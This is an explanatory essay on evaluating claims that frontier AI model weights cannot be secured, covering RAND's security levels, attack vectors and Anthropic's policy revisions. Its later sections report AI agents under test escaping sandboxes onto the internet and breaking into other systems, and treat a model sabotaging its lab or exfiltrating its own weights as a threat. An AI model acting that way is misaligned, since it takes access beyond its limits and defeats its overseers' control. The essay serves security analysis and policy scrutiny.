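# How to judge claims that frontier AI models cannot be secured

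## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train these models and sell access to them over the internet. As the models become more useful in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, governments have begun to care about protecting them as much as shareholders do. Some developers say that protecting their most powerful models from the best-equipped states is extremely hard, or currently impossible. Whether an outsider should believe them depends on what needs protecting and from whom.

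Security here means that a developer must keep other people from taking a copy of the model and keep a model under test from reaching computers outside the test. Most published work, including the five-level scale that labs and their critics both use, deals with theft.

### What a thief gets and still lacks

A trained language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed mathematical structure, and weights, which are a very large set of numbers used in that structure. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. The final weights hold everything the model has learned. They are stored as ordinary files, so anyone who can read them can copy them.

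RAND, a US policy research organisation, introduced the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It singled out model weights in that report, and its reasoning starts with cost. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The prices and models are old, but the gap between the two costs explains why theft is attractive.

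The thief also escapes the developer's control, because monitoring, filters and account bans run on the developer's servers and don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. Whoever has the copy can fine-tune it (train it a little further) for other purposes. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of graphics chips, puts the marginal cost of reusing or reselling a stolen model at almost zero.

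According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Large companies and states have the specialised chips, but a lone hacker probably does not and would do better to sell or publish the files. Publication permanently removes any reason to guard the remaining copies. The files alone do not give a thief the know-how to build the next model, so a stolen copy loses value as the field advances.

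### Where the copies are

RAND considers five environments in which a lab has to protect weights. Training clusters hold the weights while they are still changing. Research machines hold copies for experiments and fine-tuning. The lab also runs the model for its own staff. Inference servers run it to answer customers' requests. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

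Serving customers spreads the weights more widely than any other use. *CloakLM* describes rented chips, shared data centres and many regions, all holding the same weights unchanged over millions of requests. Customers expect the service to be online at all hours, so the weights can't be kept offline. There are also unplanned copies, such as a backup, a snapshot left over from training or a researcher's temporary duplicate, and one forgotten copy can undo the protection of all the others.

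Model weight files are very large, which helps the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies another advantage, which is that an inference server does predictable work, mostly multiplying matrices and sending out text. But customers legitimately call the model an enormous number of times every day, and a thief can try to hide in that traffic.

RAND's illustrative figures show how much a model's size can slow theft. Suppose each approved researcher may take one gigabyte a month out of a secure environment. One dishonest researcher would then need 1,000 months to remove a one-terabyte model, and fifty accounts, the cap RAND gives as an example, would need 20 months between them. But a thief can shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely, and RAND thinks that in some designs a quarter of the weights might already carry dangerous capabilities.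 It therefore advises planning as if the effective size were a tenth of the real one, or less. At a tenth, the fifty accounts would need two months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) instead treats a partial copy as far less valuable than a full one. Both positions are assumptions, and much of the protection that defenders expect from file size depends on which is closer to the truth.

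### Distillation, stolen ideas and escape

Weight theft differs from distillation, though the two are easy to confuse. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains a new model to imitate it from the answers, without obtaining the original's weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* therefore excludes distillation from its definition of the attack. RAND includes it because it set out to cover imitation as well as copying. RAND also includes model extraction, in which an attacker calculates the weights from the model's answers. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover the final layer of some OpenAI models, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover the remaining weights this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously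 infeasible".

Distillation and weight theft require different defences. A lab fights distillation by monitoring and limiting what customers ask, and even perfect security for the weights would not stop it. Evidence that rivals have distilled a model is therefore weak evidence that its weights cannot be secured.

A rival can also learn how a lab trains its models without accessing any of them. Such research ideas have their own security scale and are harder to guard than model weights.

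Containing a model is a different problem from protecting its weights against theft. To test whether a model can break into computers, for example, a lab gives it tools inside a sandbox, a closed-off set of machines. Containment fails when the model reaches a system outside the sandbox. The weights usually stay where they are, and the model sends out only commands. Guards and passwords at the perimeter are of little use because the lab has already put the model inside. The two problems overlap only when a model might send out a copy of its own weights, in which case limiting outgoing data helps with both.

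Isolation is difficult to maintain even when no AI system is probing it. Many Secret and Top Secret government networks run automatic tests for accidental connections to the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. RAND's levels grade only the protection of weights, so a lab could score well on them and still test its models in poorly isolated environments.

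### Thirty-eight attacks, five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an intruder closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
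- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- physical access
- the supply chain
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees

The list of attack techniques runs from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have used the great majority of these techniques in the real world. Money spent defending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a lab with flawless software can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes a technician.

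RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical source | Level meant to stop it |
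|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
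| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so a country can appear in more than one row. The same intelligence service may run a routine operation against one company and a top-priority one, with a hundred times the budget, against another. "Secure against states" could therefore mean SL4 or SL5.

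The experts also estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic defences. For planting a candidate in a sensitive job, for example, they gave attackers up to OC3 no more than a 20 per cent chance, OC4 between 40 and 60 per cent, and OC5 more than 80 per cent. Eight of the 38 vectors follow this general pattern, in that they are probably out of reach for the lower three classes and feasible for a state.

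Each of these estimates covers a single operation. RAND defines SL4 as likely to thwart "most" standard operations by leading institutions, and estimates that the top states can mount more than 100 such operations a year across all their targets. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would still have roughly a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. RAND defines SL5 even more cautiously, as a system that one could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations.

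The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Beyond SL3, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these fundamentally different views.

### A stolen login at each level

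The defence needed against credential theft grows with the security level. The attack is cheap and common. One phishing service that defeats ordinary two-step login reportedly rents for $400 a month, and in 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems by deceiving staff. Stolen credentials may give an attacker direct access to the weights, or access to a less sensitive system from which to reach them.

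At SL1, an employee has a password, often of at least eight characters, and confirms each login with a text message or an app. Each account has only the permissions the employee's role requires. These measures stop amateurs who guess passwords, but a slightly better phishing page can capture the confirmation code as well as the password.

SL2 replaces the code with a hardware security key, a device that resists phishing. Anyone working with the weights must use the key for every action, or use it again after a pause of perhaps 60 seconds. They must also connect through the company's internal network, and the system records what they do in a log that nobody can edit.

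At SL3, the defender now has to assume that the attacker already has a working account, either as a dishonest employee or by impersonating an honest one. A valid login therefore must not be enough to copy the weights. Staff work with the weights only through restricted software or on isolated machines, and RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy them. A second person must approve changes to sensitive code. Outside testers receive real employee credentials and try to do damage with them.

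An SL4 attacker may control several employees' accounts at once, which defeats a rule that two people must agree. RAND's answer is to delay changes to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours, so that someone else has time to notice. As a backstop, the hardware limits outgoing data, and no one can lift that limit by logging in.

SL5 removes most of the remaining systems that a thief could log in to. The isolated network has outside connections only where production depends on them, and other work happens on site with a colleague present. Many organisations let a few administrators or lawyers recover lost keys, which attackers like because it bypasses all other defences. SL5 removes this option, so losing a key means losing the data. The number of independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if all the others fail, rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at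 SL5.

### A scale without a target

RAND gives each level a definition, which names the attackers it should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND thinks are the minimum for stopping them. It doesn't require labs to reach any level, and it calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A lab might meet a level's definition by other means, or implement much of the benchmark and still have a gap in its security.

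How much protection a model needs depends on how much harm it could do in the wrong hands, which has to be judged separately from the lab's security level. The fact that a lab is at SL2 is grounds for criticism only if there is also an argument that its models need more protection. Similarly, RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach for the time being matters most for models dangerous enough to need SL5.

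### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and the knowledge former staff take with them. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker.

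Training methods are valuable to steal. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, while a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen training method can use it to improve every model they build afterwards.

Research knowledge can leak without anyone moving a large file. Participants in the study pointed out that the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. A lab can keep weights on a few servers and off every laptop, as SL2 already requires, but it cannot do that with knowledge its researchers need in their heads, code and messages. The experts judged some routes, such as exposed passwords and talkative former employees,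 feasible even for OC1 amateurs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their levels around compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have a complete picture. The upper levels heavily restrict private life. ISL4 imposes strict rules on foreign travel and social media, and ISL5 adds on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work with sensitive insights. Because a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it, a lab that wants to protect its insights has to protect the weights too. But it can protect its weights without protecting its insights as strongly, so it might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A developer's claim that it cannot keep its secrets from a determined state may be true of its insights without settling whether its weights can be protected.

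## Stating the claim precisely enough to test it

When a developer says that nobody can secure its models, an outsider still lacks most of what they would need to check the statement. Secure them against whom, and by when? Would the answer change if the company spent ten times as much, or trained its next model a year later? The claim becomes testable once it has this form, with all five blanks filled in:

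> The developer cannot protect [asset] against [attacker] by [date] for [money and research time], working [alone or with government help].

Developers rarely fill in all five. The context often supplies one or two, and the rest are questions to put to the company.

### The five blanks

The asset matters because training methods, weights and test environments need different defences. It also matters which copy of the weights the developer has in mind. RAND thinks that serving customers from SL5's otherwise isolated network would take further research, including developing purpose-built hardware. So the claim could be true of a model with millions of users but false of one the company has never released.

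"States" is too broad a description of the attacker, since SL4 and SL5 both concern states. The list of attackers can also shrink for political reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Those inside the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

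The date matters because security work has long lead times. RAND warned that some SL5 measures might take years to put in place. A claim that a model cannot be secured by next spring may be true only because nobody started the work two years ago.

A claim should give separate figures for money and research time. In 2025 Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on protection against criminals and ordinary corporate spies, which is mainly a salary cost. RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and a bigger budget would not necessarily make up for the lost research time.

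A lab can get help from a government that lends expertise or from rival labs that accept the same rules. People often call both "collective action", but they help in different ways. Government expertise can make a system harder to break into. An agreement among rivals doesn't change the system by itself, but it makes the burden of improving it easier to bear.

Filling in the blanks also shows which conclusions carry over to other versions of the claim. If a defence is impossible with ten years, unlimited money and government help, it is impossible with less, but a defence that is impossible with less may be possible with more. If a lab proves that it cannot stop a top-priority state operation this year, alone and without slowing its research, it has not shown that it couldn't stop a routine state operation in three years, with government help and a six-month delay to its research. Critics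 can make a similar mistake. If a lab neglected a cheap defence against criminals, it could have done better against criminals, but this doesn't show whether it could stop a state.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

Even with the blanks filled in, developers use "cannot" in four senses, and each has its own remedy.

| Meaning | The claim in full | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No known technique | Nobody knows how to build a defence that stops this attacker, at any price | Research |
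| Not in time | Engineers could build the defence, but not before the model exists | An earlier start or a later model |
| Not without losing to competitors | The developer could build it and would fall behind rivals who don't | Rules that bind the rivals too |
| Not without a state's help | The defence needs something that only a government can supply | A government programme |

Only "no known technique" is purely a claim about engineering. The other three depend partly on what companies and governments choose to do. "Not without losing to competitors" means that the company could secure its model but has decided not to, because it would fall behind. That may be the right decision, but a security engineer cannot confirm it, because it depends on a judgement about what rivals would do with the lead.

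Several of these claims can be true at once. Developers switch between them, sometimes within a paragraph, so it helps to follow one company's wording over time. Anthropic is the best company to follow because it has kept its old policies online, with dates and lists of changes.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under this voluntary policy, if a model reached a certain capability, the company would apply stricter safeguards before going further. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not match RAND's.

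Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect in March 2025, required the ASL-3 Security Standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It specified the attackers with unusual care. ASL-3 had to hold against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted attacks, but not against state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically or about ten other groups with state-level resources.

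Anthropic had not yet written the standard for the next level, the ASL-4 Security Standard, but said it would protect model weights against theft by "state-level adversaries". A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least that much protection, and the company thought it might need more. Anthropic described the safeguards in its policy as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". That is nearly the opposite of claiming that models cannot be secured, but it is hard to know how far to rely on it for a standard that did not yet exist.

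Under the policy, if Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 in time, it would use an interim measure of equal strength, such as keeping the weights on a separate isolated network. Failing that, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the standard was in place. However, if another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

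### The insiders left out

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised a footnote to change which insiders its ASL-3 Security Standard excludes. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees with considerable skill who work for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. The standard still covers insiders without such access.

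Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its list of policy versions. The company put its ASL-3 protections into effect the same month, and critics suspected that it had changed the wording at the last minute because it couldn't meet the old requirement.

The company's stated reason was that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not call for protection against these insiders, not that such protection was too difficult. In the weapons scenario, many people use a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. In the other scenario that called for ASL-3, a model does a junior researcher's job. The main danger there is that the model sabotages the company from within, and weight theft hardly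 affects that danger.

Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks may be correct for weapons, but it depends on theft and publication of the weights being unlikely. A single thief, such as a determined insider, could publish them and give many people an unguarded model that nobody could withdraw.

Critics objected more broadly that exempting insiders also exempts many outsiders. An intruder who takes over an employee's account or laptop gets that employee's access, and many groups can do that. RAND's SL3 treats the two threats together for the same reason, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system that has only reached SL2.

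Anthropic can answer that ASL-3, as written, still requires it to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, however they get in. But to stop a criminal group from using the account of an employee with access to the weights, the company must either make such accounts almost impossible to steal or ensure that a stolen one cannot copy the weights. The second measure would also stop the employee from copying them, so a lab that had it would have little need for the exemption.

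The size of the exempted group depends on how Anthropic grants access. In October 2024 the company outlined plans to end permanent high-privilege access to weights. An employee would instead request temporary access, give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. These are good controls, and the exemption did not remove them, but everyone who can make such a request is a sophisticated insider by the 2025 definition. Anthropic called the number of employees capable of theft "relatively small" but gave no figure.

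The episode mostly shows that a company can change a security promise without claiming that the original was infeasible. Anthropic changed which attackers its ASL-3 standard covered but kept the name. A reader who learned in June 2025 that the company met ASL-3 could easily have assumed that this covered insiders with access to the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover those insiders, so a lab could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

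### The rewrite of February 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026): tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for costly action; the political climate had turned against regulation; and the higher safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone.

The company said it had met ASL-3 without waiting for anyone else and "at reasonable costs". But it said the old policy's safeguards for higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action".

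Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore has one list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for models that can automate AI research.

For itself, Anthropic planned to complete "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways to resist the best-resourced attackers. It also planned to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. For the industry, it recommended that a developer make a strong argument that stealing its weights would not make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also recommended that developers guard against misuse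 by employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, which covers insiders left out in 2025.

Anthropic turned the protection against states that it had promised in 2025 into a recommendation, and put a research programme in its own plans instead. Anyone can check whether a company has launched a project, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the programme and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. But a lab can complete every project on its list and still have weights that a state could steal.

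### RAND's "currently not possible" in context

To show how hard the higher levels were, Anthropic quoted RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. The quotation is accurate and was one illustration among Anthropic's reasons, but RAND's claim is narrower in context than it looks on its own.

In the same chapter, RAND wrote that it did not believe "off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles" could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Engineers would first have to develop several of the SL5 measures, though RAND had deliberately left out any that needed novel research or might not be feasible. The main gap it named was serving customers securely. On this reading, "not possible" meant in mid-2024 that no lab could buy the necessary parts, that building them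 could take years, and that a lab would probably need a government's help to finish. This supports "not in time" and "not without a state's help" much more than "no known technique", though a few of RAND's experts did hold that no system could seriously hinder such an attacker.

By the time Anthropic's announcement used RAND's phrase, the word "currently" was about twenty months old, so whether it still held needed a fresh assessment. RAND was also describing SL5, while the strictest recommendation in Anthropic's new policy is roughly SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. But Anthropic had earlier expected that its top threshold might need more than ASL-4, so SL5 is a reasonable picture of where the old policy could have led.

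RAND and Anthropic also refer to different kinds of help. RAND wrote about help from the national security community. Anthropic used the quotation to support a point about collective action, which in its policy mainly means that other developers accept the same safeguards. An agreement among AI companies would not supply the help RAND thought was missing.

People behind the RAND report have since used its finding to argue for a national sprint towards SL5, in a proposal for IFP, a US think tank. This implies that they believe SL5 can be built.

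### What the policy says now

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, keeps the two lists and the SL4 recommendation. The company still says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following its own industry-wide recommendations.

It did change the threshold for automated AI research, which triggers the most demanding recommendations. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. The company would not count the second condition as met if AI tools do much of the research but overall progress is steady or slowing. An outsider who wants to fill in the blank for the date has to use these definitions, because they determine when the stronger security is due.

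An appendix on competitors reveals more about what Anthropic thinks it can do. The company promises to meet the standard of its industry-wide recommendations if it has, or is about to have, a model above this threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. It would delay development and deployment "as needed" until it met that standard or lost its significant lead. It makes a similar promise for when all relevant competitors have strong protections. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

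A company's promise to wait until it meets a standard makes sense only if the company expects to be able to meet it. The appendix therefore suggests that Anthropic thinks it could reach security at about SL4 given time, but that competition stops it from promising this outright, which in the company's own terms is "not without losing to competitors".

Anthropic makes security commitments in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as well as in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents cover how the company protects model weights, so a measure missing from one may appear in the other.

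### Whether Anthropic was right to revise

The case for the rewrite begins with the problem of a promise Anthropic did not think it could keep. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have obliged the company to meet a standard it thought was out of reach, or to stop. Staff assessing the model would have been under constant pressure to find that it fell just short of the threshold, or that the safeguards were just good enough. Anthropic pointed out that it could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily. Instead, it changed the policy openly, before it reached the higher levels.

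Defenders of the rewrite add that state-proof security within about two years would have required either a pause, possibly lasting years, or releasing models only in very limited settings. They argue that if Anthropic alone had done this, less careful developers would have set the pace, and the company would have lost the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. They think it is better to set ambitious but achievable goals and publish the remaining gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) started out sceptical of the risk reports that the new policy requires, but changed his mind because Anthropic was voluntarily disclosing alarming information. His support depends on the company not leaving out the worst information.

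Critics reply that a conditional promise is worth something only if it is kept when keeping it becomes hard. People outside Anthropic had understood its old policy as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready, and some say they made career decisions on that basis. If Anthropic could drop the condition once it began to constrain the company, the policy was only a statement of current intentions. Critics also reject the idea that Anthropic is a careful company among careless ones. A company that matches its rivals' speed because they are careless is, in that respect, behaving as they do, and every lab can justify its speed by pointing to the others.

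The dates support the critics on one point, because they show that RAND's judgement on SL5 cannot be what changed Anthropic's mind. RAND published it in 2024, and Anthropic listed the same report among its security guidance in May 2025, in the policy that called the safeguards achievable. Anthropic says it expected from the beginning that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company, and that it had hoped governments would step in by then. By its own account, it changed its mind because the politics changed. Critics can fairly ask why the early versions of the policy did not make the promise depend on government action, if the company was counting on it.

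Anthropic and its critics agree that the old policy forced the company to build better safeguards, which is why the critics wanted to keep it. They disagree about whether a target that a company cannot meet still pushes it to improve or mainly encourages it to distort its own risk assessments. The ASL-3 experience cannot settle this, because ASL-3 turned out to be achievable, at least in its revised form.

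### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind filled the blanks

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, made its commitments conditional. In 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest reserved for systems that carry out AI research largely without humans. Google DeepMind made these recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. The framework therefore uses RAND's security levels to specify the attacker, but the rest of the commitment may depend on what competitors do.

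In its Preparedness Framework from the same period, OpenAI set a "High" security standard and promised to define a "Critical" one later. The High standard listed sensible areas of work but did not specify which attackers it should stop, so an outsider could not tell which RAND level it corresponded to. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, show that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

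In 2025, none of the three companies had unconditionally promised to protect its weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. All three cited what rivals might do as a reason. If any of them says such protection is impossible, readers should ask whether the obstacle is technical or competitive.

### Risk reports and models that are hard to contain

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers only catastrophic risks, divided into three threat models, as they stood on 15 July 2026. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A rival who stole the weights to save on training costs would do the company great damage, but not necessarily cause harm of that kind. The report also leaves out models released after 15 July, including Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's policy requires a report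 to include an unreleased model only if the company has determined that the model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. The report could therefore find that catastrophic risk is low even if a capable state could steal the weights.

The August report included one unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no current plans to release it and was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Both companies were describing how hard it is to measure what a model can do, which is separate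 from whether they can keep it from being stolen.

Statements by staff come closer to a claim about containment. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. "Hard" is weaker than "impossible". This claim also fills the blanks differently, since the asset is every system outside the test and the attacker is the model itself. Because models grow more capable with each generation, containing last year's model is poor evidence that next year's can be contained.

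Anthropic has used similar language in its own name. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it wrote that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging", that better monitoring gets harder as models advance, and that this is "unsettled science". These statements are much closer to "no known technique" than anything the company has written about protecting weights at SL4, but they concern predicting and detecting what a model will try to do. A lab can block a test machine's internet connection without knowing what the model will try to do. When a developer says that a model is hard to contain, it helps to ask whether the model got through a closed barrier or the lab had left a way out.

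### One sentence, four claims

Anthropic said that its earlier safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Suppose the asset is the weights of a model that can automate AI research, and the deadline is the day the company has such a model. The statement could then mean any of the following.

1. **No known technique.** "Nobody knows how to stop a state from stealing these weights while the model is serving customers, whatever we spend." RAND lends this some support at SL5, where it thought that serving customers needed more research. At SL4 Anthropic's own promise to delay until it meets the standard counts against it.

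2. **Not in time.** "We cannot finish the work for SL4 before we have the model." To test this, an outsider needs a project plan with start dates and a forecast of when the model will arrive. The claim can be true and still reflect badly on the company, if it could have started earlier.

3. **Not without losing to competitors.** "We could reach SL4, but the delay would cost us our lead." This fits the words "without collective action" best. It turns on two numbers, the months of delay and the months of lead. If the work would take six months and the nearest rival is three months behind, the claim holds. If the rival is a year behind, it fails, and under the July 2026 policy Anthropic would then be expected to wait.

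4. **Not without a state's help.** "We cannot reach SL5 unless the government assists us." RAND supports this directly, with the qualification "likely", and makes no such statement about SL4. A company that relies on this claim should be able to say what help it needs, whether it has asked for it, and what the government answered.

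## Which evidence separates infeasibility from too little effort

When a lab has not reached a given security level, either it could not have done so under the conditions it named, even with full effort, or it could have and did too little. An outsider has to choose between these explanations using partial evidence, such as a news story about a break-in, a policy document or a promise to do better. Most of this evidence fits both explanations. Break-ins, for example, happen to careless labs and also to careful labs facing an attacker nobody can stop.

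Evidence helps separate infeasibility from too little effort only if it is more probable under one explanation than under the other. In many arguments about AI security, people skip this comparison and check only whether the evidence fits the explanation they already prefer.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The comparison is easiest to calculate with odds. Someone who thinks a level is three times as likely to be unreachable as reachable has odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3, which is a probability of 75 per cent. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

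> New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio
>
> Likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the level is unreachable ÷ probability of the evidence if it is reachable

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the lab's claim, and one below 1 counts against it. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, even if the evidence looks dramatic.

A lab's announcement that a security level is impossible to reach often has a likelihood ratio near 1. A lab that had hit a real limit would probably say so, but a lab that wanted to avoid the expense might well say the same thing. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio would be 1.2, and someone who had put the chance of infeasibility at 50 per cent would raise it to about 55 per cent.

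A lab can neglect easy measures and also face a hard problem, so proof of neglect does not settle the question either. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see both in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that known methods would have prevented the incident, but that nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling agents as they become more capable.

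### Five observations and their weight

If a lab lacks an inexpensive control that ordinary companies use, such as multi-factor login, engineering limits cannot be the reason. But this is only weak evidence about whether SL5 is reachable, because a lab in a hurry might skip the control either way. Break-ins by small teams are also weak evidence. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes a break-in at OpenAI by researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India. We can infer little from it about whether OpenAI could stop a thousand-person operation.

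**A fix that appears within weeks of public pressure** is strong evidence that the lab had underinvested in that fix, since it evidently knew how to make it and had the resources to do so. In a satirical newsletter, *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*, Ciaran Martin (2026), a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out that Anthropic committed to testing its models in sandboxes disconnected from the internet by default only after its agents had intruded on other people's systems. Security researchers had worked that way since about 2009 to 2011. Anthropic's commitment is weaker evidence than a working fix would be, and a quick fix for one gap doesn't show that a lab could close all the others. If a lab under the same pressure worked hard on a fix for two years and still failed, that would support its claim that the problem is hard.

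**A published gap analysis supports a lab's claim if it names the technical bottleneck.** A gap analysis compares what a lab has with what a security level requires. If it names a component that nobody can yet supply, other engineers can check whether that is true. One candidate is confidential computing, which is hardware that shields data even from the machine's operator while the machine is working on it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says many experts see this technology as a key building block. He wrote that the available versions did not scale to production-size models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers.

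A lab that calls SL5 impossible can now be expected to say which requirement it cannot meet, because outsiders have published detailed targets. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for running trained models at SL5. Neither document proves that anyone can build such a facility in time.

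**Comparable organisations that meet the standard** can be the strongest evidence against a claim of infeasibility. To be comparable, they should face similar attackers and use what they protect in a similar way. Brundage's examples are nuclear weapons and the root keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. A stolen root key could be worth billions of dollars, yet certificate authorities routinely keep their keys safe.

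Both comparisons are imperfect. A root key is tiny and its owner seldom needs it, while a lab's servers use the weights for every customer request. Brundage expects a similar objection about nuclear weapons and replies that they too have to be ready for use, so security and availability can go together. But he concedes that labs cannot copy everything the nuclear establishment does. For example, US frontier labs depend on many researchers who aren't citizens, so they could not require everyone to hold a security clearance.

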